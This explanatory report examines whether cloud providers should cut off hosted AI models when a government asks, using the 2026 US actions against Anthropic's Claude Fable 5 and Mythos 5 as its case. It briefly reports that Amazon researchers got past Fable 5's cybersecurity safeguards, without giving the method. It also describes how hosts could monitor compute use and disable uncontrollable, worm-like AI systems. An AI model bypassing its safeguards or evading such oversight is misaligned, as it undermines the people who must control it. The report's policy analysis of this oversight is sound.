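# Should cloud providers be able to cut off hosted AI models at government request?

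## How AI models are hosted and who can turn one off

Most people who use an advanced AI model never have a copy of it. They send text over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs on someone else's computers and returns a reply. A model used this way is called a hosted model. A company that rents out such computers and runs other firms' software on them is a cloud provider, or host. The largest hosts, often called hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which together hold about two thirds of the market. A host may be able to stop a model that runs on its machines. Whether it should do so when a government asks became a practical question in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two of its Claude models for every customer after a US government directive.

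Lawyers and engineers commonly picture the AI industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud, models and applications. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) gives the example of a person asking ChatGPT for a joke. ChatGPT is an application that calls a model, OpenAI's GPT-4. The model runs on a cloud platform, Microsoft's Azure, which needs chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes each layer as depending on those beneath it while keeping some operational independence. If a company low in the stack refuses service, everything that relies on it stops, but a firm higher up can sometimes find another supplier. One company may also occupy several layers. Google runs a cloud and trains its own Gemini models, so it is both host and developer of those models.

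"Developer" here means the company that trained the model. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights private and offer access only through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Who can turn a model off depends mostly on who holds the weights and whose machines are running it.

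### What happens when a user sends a prompt

Suppose a law firm's software sends a question to Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of AI models. The software sends the text (the prompt) to a web address tied to the firm's account, along with the name of the model version the firm has set up and a key or short-lived token that identifies the sender. The service checks the key or token, confirms that the account has permission, and finds the model. Chips then run the prompt through the model's weights to generate a reply, which the service returns to the software. The usage is added to the firm's monthly Azure bill.

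Any of these checks can fail. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists the error messages for an invalid key, an account without permission, a model that the service cannot find, and a customer over its usage limit. The checks exist for reasons such as billing and security, but an operator can also use them to end someone's access without changing any hardware or deleting any files.

Many services also screen the text. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes a filter that checks prompts and outputs for harmful content in real time. The models do not store prompts or outputs, so any record of a conversation is kept by the host, the developer or the customer.

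### Three hosting arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a developer rents raw computing power. Developers often do this because data centres are so expensive to build, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which cites OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with AWS and Google Cloud. The developer loads its own weights onto the machines, runs its own software and sells access under its own name. The host sees rather little of this. At a minimum, it has billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is used, which are probably enough to distinguish training a large model from running it. The host would need direct access to the customer's code and data to find out what data the model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, and presumably also to read what users type.

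In the second arrangement, the cloud provider sells the model through its own catalogue. Amazon's is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry, and Google's is part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which offers Claude and models from the French developer Mistral as a managed service. The customer picks a model, pays through the cloud bill and does not have to manage any machines.

Either the cloud provider or the developer may operate a model listed in the provider's catalogue. AWS operates the models on Bedrock. It keeps each developer's models in a dedicated AWS account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS. According to AWS's comparison of the two products, Anthropic operates that service and sets its usage limits, while AWS handles sign-in, access control and billing.

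On Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic always operates the Claude service, either on Azure's machines or on what it calls its own infrastructure. Its Fable and Mythos models are available only on the latter, so a customer can buy Claude Fable from Microsoft and pay for it on an Azure bill while the model runs elsewhere. It may well run on another cloud, since Anthropic has partnerships with AWS and Google. In that case, a host the customer has never dealt with could also stop the service.

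The catalogue owner's access to prompts and outputs varies just as much, and it has been growing for the strongest models. AWS's *Data retention* explains that most models on Bedrock need no human review, and that AWS stores nothing where a model permits it. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. AWS does not pass the material to Anthropic. A customer that has set its account to keep no data cannot use these models unless it qualifies for an exemption. Google's rules go further. Under Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google logs every prompt and response for a list of "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI for up to 30 days, with some exemptions. Both Google and the developer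 run automated tools over the logs, and customers of Fable 5 must agree to share their data with Anthropic.

The firm best placed to notice misuse of the same Anthropic model depends on the platform. It is AWS on Bedrock, Anthropic on Foundry, and both Google and Anthropic on Google Cloud. A host that receives a government warning about a model may have no evidence of its own to check the warning against.

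The remaining arrangement does not need the developer's continued involvement. A customer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented machines. Microsoft offers a version in which it places the weights on virtual machines reserved for one customer, who then manages them; a customer who downloads the weights chooses where to run them and is responsible for the data. The host again rents out the machines and has billing records and hardware readings, but it may not know which model is running, and the developer sees nothing. Cloud catalogues also offer open-weight models as managed services (Bedrock carries several of OpenAI's), and the catalogue's owner controls these entries as it does any other. But a customer who loses access to one can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

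### The ways to cut a model off

A cut-off is any step a host or developer takes to stop some or all users from using a model. There are four main ones.

| Step | Who can take it | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling the model | The developer, wherever it operates the service | That model, for chosen users or for everyone | The developer's other models, and any copy that someone else operates |
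| Removing a catalogue entry | The cloud provider that owns the catalogue | That model, for customers of that catalogue | The rest of the catalogue, and the same model on other clouds or from the developer directly |
| Closing or suspending an account | The host or the developer, each for its own customers | One model or the whole service, for that customer | The model, for everybody else |
| Withdrawing computing power | The host that rents out the machines | Everything the tenant runs on them | Whatever the tenant runs on other hosts' machines or its own |

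On 12 June 2026, AWS posted a notice saying that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer everywhere. The notice is preserved in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a page from the outage tracker IsDown. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported the same news that day. Anthropic apparently had to ask because AWS operates Bedrock and the developer has no access to the account that holds its model. On Foundry, where Anthropic runs the service itself, it could presumably withdraw a model without asking the cloud provider.

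The step left every other model on Bedrock available, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, but it took effect very quickly. Models normally leave the catalogue on a published timetable. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives June 2027 as the earliest retirement date, with a winding-down period of at least six months. Customers who could have planned on a year of service lost access three days after launch. When the government lifted its restrictions at the end of the month, Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 on its own services the next day and on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

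Suspending an account is routine by comparison. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company can suspend a customer's access to a single model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the applicable terms or does not answer its inquiries. Google Cloud has a similar rule for severe or repeated abuse. The effect of a suspension depends on what the host supplies. If AWS closed a customer's access to Claude Platform on AWS, the customer would lose the AWS login and billing but could try to sign up with Anthropic directly.

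Withdrawing computing power is the least selective step a host can take. Shutting down a developer's machines stops every model on them, including those nobody has complained about, along with any training under way and every application other firms have built on those models. The host would struggle to stop just one model, because in this arrangement it rents out hardware and has no ready way to pick out one set of weights. A developer with spare capacity at a second host could resume there, but large datasets take time to transfer, and Ramzanali notes that cloud providers charge customers for taking data out.

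For an open-weight model on rented machines, the developer's step in the table does not apply, because the developer cannot disable a model once its weights are public. The host can still close the customer's account or stop the machines if it knows which account to close, but the customer can start again wherever it has another copy of the weights.

### Able, permitted, required or forbidden

Arguments about cut-offs often confuse several separate questions, including whether a host is able to stop a model and whether it is permitted to. Ability is a matter of engineering and depends on the hosting arrangements described above. AWS can stop Claude on Bedrock, while Microsoft can remove Claude Fable from Foundry but cannot stop it from running. Permission depends on the host's contracts and the general law. The suspension terms of AWS and Google cover customers who misbehave, but they do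 not settle whether a provider may drop a customer who has broken no rules at an official's request.

A host is *required* to act only if a law or valid order obliges it to. It might be *forbidden* to act, for instance by a neutrality rule, which bars an infrastructure company from blocking, slowing or disfavouring lawful customers. These questions are separate, so a host may be able and permitted to stop a model without being required to. In that case the decision is the company's own, even if an official letter prompted it.

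The difference between a government request and a government order matters because the recipient may refuse a request, which has no legal force of its own. An order binds the recipient under a stated law and carries penalties for disobedience. Officials can make a request hard to refuse by hinting that a company will lose contracts or face new investigations if it doesn't comply. In the United States, this kind of pressure is known as jawboning.

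The US Commerce Department can restrict a single company's exports without a court order by sending it an "is informed" letter, which tells the company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the department has done this fairly regularly to control semiconductor sales to China, and the June directive most likely rested on the same export-control statute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

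In the June cut-off, the government's order went to the developer, Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic later explained that it disabled the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. AWS cited a request from Anthropic to its own customers and mentioned no order addressed to AWS. A host can thus carry out a government's decision without the government having publicly told it to do anything.

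There are three competing views on what rule cloud providers should follow. The first is that they should have a legal duty to stop models that break the rules or get out of control. Heim and colleagues defend a version of this view. The second is that they should have to serve all lawful customers on equal terms, as common carriers such as railways and telephone companies do. Ramzanali has drafted a neutrality rule for the cloud along these lines. The third is that each provider should decide for itself whom it serves and which government requests it grants, within its contracts and the ordinary law.

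## Two US government actions against Anthropic's models in 2026

In the first half of 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic twice, and both times the companies hosting its models had to work out what the action required of them. The Pentagon acted in February, during a dispute over how the military could use Claude. In June the Commerce Department issued a letter restricting who could use Anthropic's two newest models. Officials and Anthropic give different accounts of both episodes, especially of the hours before the June letter.

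### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Claude was the only AI model in use on the US military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*. The military had used it in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In a dispute over the terms of use, Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and against weapons that fire without human involvement, while the Pentagon wanted every AI supplier to make its models available for "all lawful purposes".

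Pentagon officials argued that both of Anthropic's categories have large grey areas, and that the military could not work with a supplier if it had to debate individual cases. In their view, the military decides how to use a tool it has bought, under its own standards and procedures. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final offer", saying the company could not agree to it in good conscience.

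The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. That designation means the government has found that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, and it bars them from certain government work. The government has usually reserved it for companies from rival countries, such as China's Huawei. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". One defence official told Axios that disentangling Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass". The Pentagon and other agencies got six months to switch to other suppliers.

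A source told Axios that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the talks, was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted his announcement. According to the source, the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including location records, browsing histories and financial information from data brokers. Another source said the Pentagon had quickly turned to OpenAI, even though that company had similar limits.

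### What Hegseth's statement meant for the hosts

In his statement of 27 February, Hegseth also said that no military contractor may conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services to the US military, and each also rents machines to Anthropic, sells its models, or both. Read literally, the statement would have made each company choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If all three had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would presumably have lost most of the computing power it needs to train and run its models. Claude could then have become unavailable to hospitals, banks and private users with no connection to the military, although Hegseth had not told anyone to switch a model off.

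Axios described a narrower practical requirement at the time, under which companies working with the Pentagon would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their own workflows. That would have restricted what a host's staff could use, but it would not obviously have stopped the host from selling Claude to other customers. Anthropic rejected Hegseth's broader claim the same evening and said it would challenge any designation in court.

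The formal notice that followed in March was also narrower than Hegseth's statement. Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said that Claude would stay available to their customers for work outside defence. Customers could therefore not use Claude for defence contracts, but companies without such contracts could carry on as before.

In the days before the notice, Hegseth, a cabinet member, had publicly described a ban, but no formal document imposed it. The hosts had large military contracts at stake. This is close to jawboning, though Hegseth aimed his statement mainly at Anthropic. The hosts did not cut Claude off for their ordinary customers, but they are very large companies with their own lawyers. A smaller host that depended on one defence contract might have done so.

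### The court rulings

Anthropic's challenge produced two different rulings because the government had made parallel designations under two laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

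On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. In June, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein had called the designation "legally dubious" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The judges who have considered the two designations are divided.

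The majority's reasoning matters for hosted models in general because a military customer may see a developer's ability to change or withdraw its model as a danger. The Commerce Department relied on that same ability in June, when it needed Anthropic to stop people from using two models.

### The launch and the letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, with strong limits on cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer limits, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 appeared the same day on Google Cloud and in Microsoft's Foundry catalogue.

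The government knew that the release was coming. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given notice several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Officials remember the preparations differently. According to Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), several sources said the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of an executive order on AI, which Trump had signed a week earlier.

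On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a host of its models, called administration officials. Its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and obtained cybersecurity help that the model was supposed to withhold. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

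Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Amodei reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He set out a procedure for licence applications, but the requirement took effect at once, so in practice the company had to stop foreign access that evening.

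The order reached well beyond users in rival countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore covered allied governments, foreign companies and many foreigners working in America. It also covered some of Anthropic's staff, and Rozenshtein pointed out that these might include researchers the company needed to fix the problem. US citizens could lawfully have kept using both models if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

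Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick justified the order by citing a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the specific security concern, and Bloomberg's reporters also found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Whether export law allowed the order is also disputed.

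### The request before the order

Officials asked Anthropic to act before they ordered it to. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on the Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The source said the caller cited a "national security threat" and gave no further details. Anthropic has not mentioned this call in its published statements, so the account of the 90-minute deadline comes from people close to the company who spoke anonymously.

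David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI and crypto czar, gave another account on X that weekend. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found a way past the safeguards, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and officials then reluctantly imposed export controls. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety and denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. His account may be partly second-hand, because the opening of the post, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, says that he has talked to people inside and outside government and is setting out what he believes to be true.

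Other officials broadly supported his account. According to Nolan, some told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of trying to work with the company, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in comments to Fox Business. An official said the company had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat, and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

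The two sides agree that the government first made a request, Fable 5 stayed online, and a binding order arrived later that afternoon. They disagree on whether officials offered Anthropic a real chance to repair the safeguards and keep the model running, which affects how the episode looks as a precedent. If Sacks is right, the company turned down a reasonable request and the government used its legal powers as a fallback. If the Anthropic source is right, officials demanded that the company recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people within 90 minutes, without showing it the evidence.

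They also disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. Sacks wrote that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed turned up a small number of minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, was one of the few outsiders to comment after reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, although it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it.

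Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion when he celebrated the export controls and wrote that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. But an official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the administration. The public evidence does not establish the motive. Sacks's denial and Hegseth's remarks both came after the decision, and neither man signed the letter.

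### Who switched the models off

Anthropic chose to comply by shutting off access worldwide, which took effect later that evening. The programmer Simon Willison had a script send Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's API. His log, on *Simon Willison's Weblog* (2026), records a normal reply just before 9:58 pm Eastern time and an error at 9:59, with a message to use Opus 4.8 instead. His access ended a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

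AWS shut down the models on Amazon's Bedrock at Anthropic's request. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves AWS's notice, time-stamped 9:26 pm, about half an hour before Willison lost access. The models may not have stopped on Bedrock first, though, since AWS may have posted the notice before finishing the shutdown.

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant the same day (GitHub, 2026). It gave Anthropic's announcement as the reason and sent users to Anthropic's statement for more information. GitHub sells an application built on other companies' models, so it was passing on a decision from the model layer below it.

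Less is documented about Microsoft's Foundry and Google Cloud. Both companies' launch announcements are still online with no notice of the suspension. Anthropic probably withdrew the models from Foundry without Microsoft's help, while Google may have had to act itself, as AWS did. Customers on both platforms evidently lost access, because Anthropic promised at the end of June to restore it.

No public evidence shows that the government sent an order to any host. Lutnick addressed his letter to Amodei and imposed the licence requirement on Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the measures as "targeted, company-specific actions" in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), though it adds that they have also created uncertainty for the cloud industry. AWS and GitHub both pointed to Anthropic when they explained the shutdown to customers. "Is informed"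 letters are private, so a host could have received one without the public knowing, but Anthropic's request is enough to explain what the hosts did.

The hosts also kept doing business with Anthropic while the June order was in effect. On 29 June, with Fable 5 still offline, Microsoft announced that Claude was generally available in Foundry, which Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) noted with some surprise. The hosts treated the order as a restriction on two models and kept offering the other Claude models. The order affected their business with Anthropic much less than Hegseth's statement could have, although far more users noticed the order.

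### How access came back

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and that this action did not meet that standard. Senior technical staff travelled to Washington over the weekend, and some met Commerce officials on Monday, 15 June. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the US government over the directive. According to Harvard Law Review, the suit's central argument is that letting someone use a model over the internet does not export the model.

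The government first eased the restrictions on Friday, 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide that model to organisations listed in an annex to his letter. He credited talks that had "yielded significant progress" and said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie (2026) reported that the clearance also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Without that provision, even an American company on the list would have had to keep its foreign employees from using the model.

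Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed offline for several more days. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were, because it could check a short list of organisations but not the general public. But Amazon's report about Fable 5 had also kept the less restricted Mythos 5 from its defensive users for two weeks.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to tell officials about malicious activity, to search for security risks and address them, and to contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

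In its own, longer description of its commitments, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant bypasses and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presents some of this as a continuation of nearly two years of voluntary testing with the government and the rest as new proposals. It made the new proposals after a shutdown took its best public model off the market, so it is hard to say how voluntary they were.

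Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies, and reported that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old classifier did. Anthropic maintained that the original finding was minor, and said that several weaker models had matched Fable 5's results in its tests. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and thought both were extraordinarily strong.

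Asked about the decision in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). White House and Treasury officials had clearly taken part in the calls on 12 June, so Kessler's answer concerns the formal procedure and does not mean that the Commerce Department acted alone.

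The table lists Hegseth's statement and the telephone request separately from the formal actions that followed them, because the hosts and Anthropic could respond to each differently.

| Action | Who was addressed | Instrument | Who carried it out | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's statement, 27 February | Military contractors, including the three largest hosts | Public statement | No large host cut off its ordinary customers | Until the narrower notice in March | Claude stayed available outside defence work |
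| Pentagon designation, formal notice in March | Anthropic, with effects on defence contractors | Supply-chain-risk designations under two laws | The Pentagon and its contractors | The designation upheld on appeal still stood in mid-November | A California court ruled against one in August; an appeals court upheld the other 2–1 on 25 September; Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October |
| Call to Anthropic, 12 June | Anthropic | Telephone request | Nobody | 90 minutes, according to an Anthropic source | Fable 5 stayed online and an order followed |
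| Commerce Department letter, 12 June | Anthropic, through Amodei | "Is informed" letter requiring an export licence | Anthropic on its own services, AWS on Bedrock, GitHub in Copilot | 12 to 30 June; access returned from 1 July | Mythos 5 partly cleared on 26 June; all controls lifted after Anthropic made security commitments |

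## The case for cloud providers as a safety cut-off

Anthropic obeyed the June order within five hours, so the government did not have to test its powers against a developer that refused. Supporters of a safety cut-off at the cloud want somebody other than the developer to be able to stop a dangerous model, and they think cloud providers, which own the data centres, are best placed to do it. Heim and colleagues made the fullest version of this case in March 2024. They argued that cloud providers should be legally required to help governments oversee "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

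The proposal would keep the existing duties on developers, add new ones for hosts, and put those duties into law. Hosts would act under rules and powers that everyone could read beforehand, rather than in response to a telephone call like the one Anthropic reportedly received on 12 June.

### Why start with the data centre

The argument is that a regulator could reach most frontier developers through a handful of hosts, because few companies can afford the necessary hardware. Developers train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which had to sit close together with the methods of 2024. Chips are also easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. An inspector can find and count them, and their owner can deny access to them. Both are much harder to do with an algorithm that has already spread.

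Hosts would also give governments a way to check what developers report about themselves. Governments often depend on these reports, and Heim and colleagues think developers have growing reasons to obscure the results. A host could compare its billing records with what the developer reported and tell the regulator if they did not match.

The paper also presents hosts as a more precise tool than export controls on chips. A government cannot easily recover an exported chip, but a host can end a rental the same day. The paper acknowledges that all of this depends on frontier AI continuing to need large data centres, which better hardware or software could change.

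### The four roles

Heim and colleagues give hosts four roles and assess how far hosts could already perform each.

| Role | What the host does | Example | Feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft or sabotage | Keeping thieves away from a model's weights | Against opportunistic attackers, yes; against state-backed hackers, no |
| Record keeper | Keeps records of who uses how much computing power | Tracing the customer behind a system after an accident | Yes, and hosts already keep most of the records |
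| Verifier | Checks who customers are and what they say about their work | Checking that a developer has reported a large training run | Probably, for identity and the scale of the work; for code and data, only by looking at them |
| Enforcer | Limits or ends access to computing power | Refusing to run a model that lacks a required licence | For a whole account, yes; for a single model, no |

Cloud providers could enforce AI rules in several ways, the most severe of which is closing a customer's account. A provider could refuse to start a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. It could slow a customer's work while officials look into a warning, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. It could also stop a single job, reduce the customer's computing capacity or impose a fine. One proposal would have providers disable AI systems that nobody can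 control, such as one that behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine.

They rate closing an account as highly feasible, since hosts do it all the time, but they say hosts cannot yet stop a particular model, including a worm-like one, without looking at the customer's code or data. Stopping the worm in that example might therefore mean stopping everything else the customer runs. That may be acceptable in an emergency, but it would be a poor way to carry out an order like the one in June, which covered only two models.

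US law did not give hosts this role when Heim and colleagues published their paper. The government planned to make hosts restrict the accounts of foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but nothing explicitly required a host to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might do harm later. The plan did not cover risks from American developers. Heim and colleagues call for new legislation that defines when a developer may use computing power on a given scale, sets up formal channels between hosts and regulators, and lets developers appeal.

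### What a host can see without reading customer data

A cloud provider's billing data already show which chips a customer has rented and for how many hours, and its maintenance systems already measure how much power the machines draw and how much data passes between them. Some providers also record how heavily each chip is used.

A host can use billing data alone to estimate the most computing a customer could have done. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the customer is likely to achieve, and the rental time. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training runs. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 34% of their top speed for 90 days, to reach that threshold. Very few customers rent on that scale,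 so a host could ignore nearly all the others.

The other readings help to show what the chips are doing. A large training run keeps its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, moves data between machines in recognisable patterns and exchanges little data with the internet. A model that serves the public has to answer a stream of outside requests. According to interviews with six commercial hosts, hosts often already collect this kind of information to improve their services.

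These methods are much more useful for finding unreported training runs than for catching misuse of a finished model. A host can probably tell from its readings that a customer is running a large model for many users, but not whether the model is helping with a school essay or an attack on a hospital's computers. If the June order had gone to a company that only rented machines to Anthropic, someone would have had to tell that company which machines were running Fable 5.

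### Ready-made models fall outside the definition

Heim and colleagues write about companies that provide hardware for customers to use largely as they like. A footnote excludes services that offer access to ready-made models, as Amazon's Bedrock does. Their argument therefore does not directly cover AWS's removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from Bedrock, the clearest example of a host withdrawing a model in 2026. They add only that the roles they describe could also help if governments wanted to regulate such services.

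Their scheme would in one respect work better for a catalogue than for rented hardware, because a catalogue's owner can easily remove a single model. But the authors defend the scheme's burden on the grounds that it would fall on a few very large companies and that hosts would not read customers' data. Removing a model from a catalogue would affect customers of every size, and AWS and Google already keep prompts and replies for some of the strongest models in their catalogues. Anyone who wants a legal duty to cut off catalogue models therefore needs a separate argument about privacy and the effect on small customers.

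### The comparison with banks and airlines

Governments have given private companies similar duties before. Airlines have to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in certain cases. Some countries make telephone and internet companies store information about customers' activities for a set time. Cloud providers already have duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

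Banking is the closest model. Banks must identify their customers, including the people who ultimately own a client company. They examine risky customers more closely, ask them to explain odd transactions, and act to stop illegal flows of money. Heim and colleagues would have cloud providers do most of this, and they expect the cloud version to involve far fewer firms. Ramzanali's figures support this expectation, since the three largest US commercial banks hold 35% of their market, while the hyperscalers hold two thirds of theirs.

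The comparison with airlines and banks works well for record keeping and identity checks, but less well for the cut-off itself. An airline that refuses boarding leaves one passenger behind, and a bank that freezes an account mainly affects the account's owner. A host that closes a developer's account may stop a service that millions of other people use. This is closer to grounding a whole airline, which governments have specialist safety regulators to decide. Heim and colleagues seem to accept the need for something similar, since they suggest a central authority for AI risk within the Commerce Department.

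### Customer-identification rules since 2021

A cloud provider that does not know who its customers are is of limited use as a safety cut-off. The US government has been trying to make providers check since 19 January 2021, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. The order told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The later proposal (Justia, 2024) bases the requirement on the president's emergency economic powers, which concern dealings with foreigners. This helps explain why the rules left out American customers.

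Executive Order 14110 widened the plan to cover foreign companies that resell US cloud services, and told the Commerce Department to require reports on foreign customers who train large AI models (Arnold & Porter, 2024). In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required hosts to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, hosts would also have needed procedures for customers they could not verify, with steps such as extra monitoring or closing the account.

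According to National Law Review, the proposal also aimed to let the department prohibit or restrict access to US cloud services for certain foreign persons, or for people in certain countries. Hosts would have had to act once the government named a customer or a country.

The proposed rule probably would not have covered customers of a model catalogue. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* quotes a definition that includes services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". Akin expected the definition to apply broadly to cloud services, but a customer who only sends prompts to Claude on Bedrock is using software that others chose and set up.

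Critics thought the identity checks covered too many people. Heim and colleagues cite a report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, for complaints that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyber threats, intrude on privacy and make US hosts less competitive. They would instead check only customers who use enough computing power for frontier AI, including American ones. Ramzanali also recommends customer-identification rules, even though he wants a neutrality rule, so supporters of a cut-off are not the only ones who favor identity checks.

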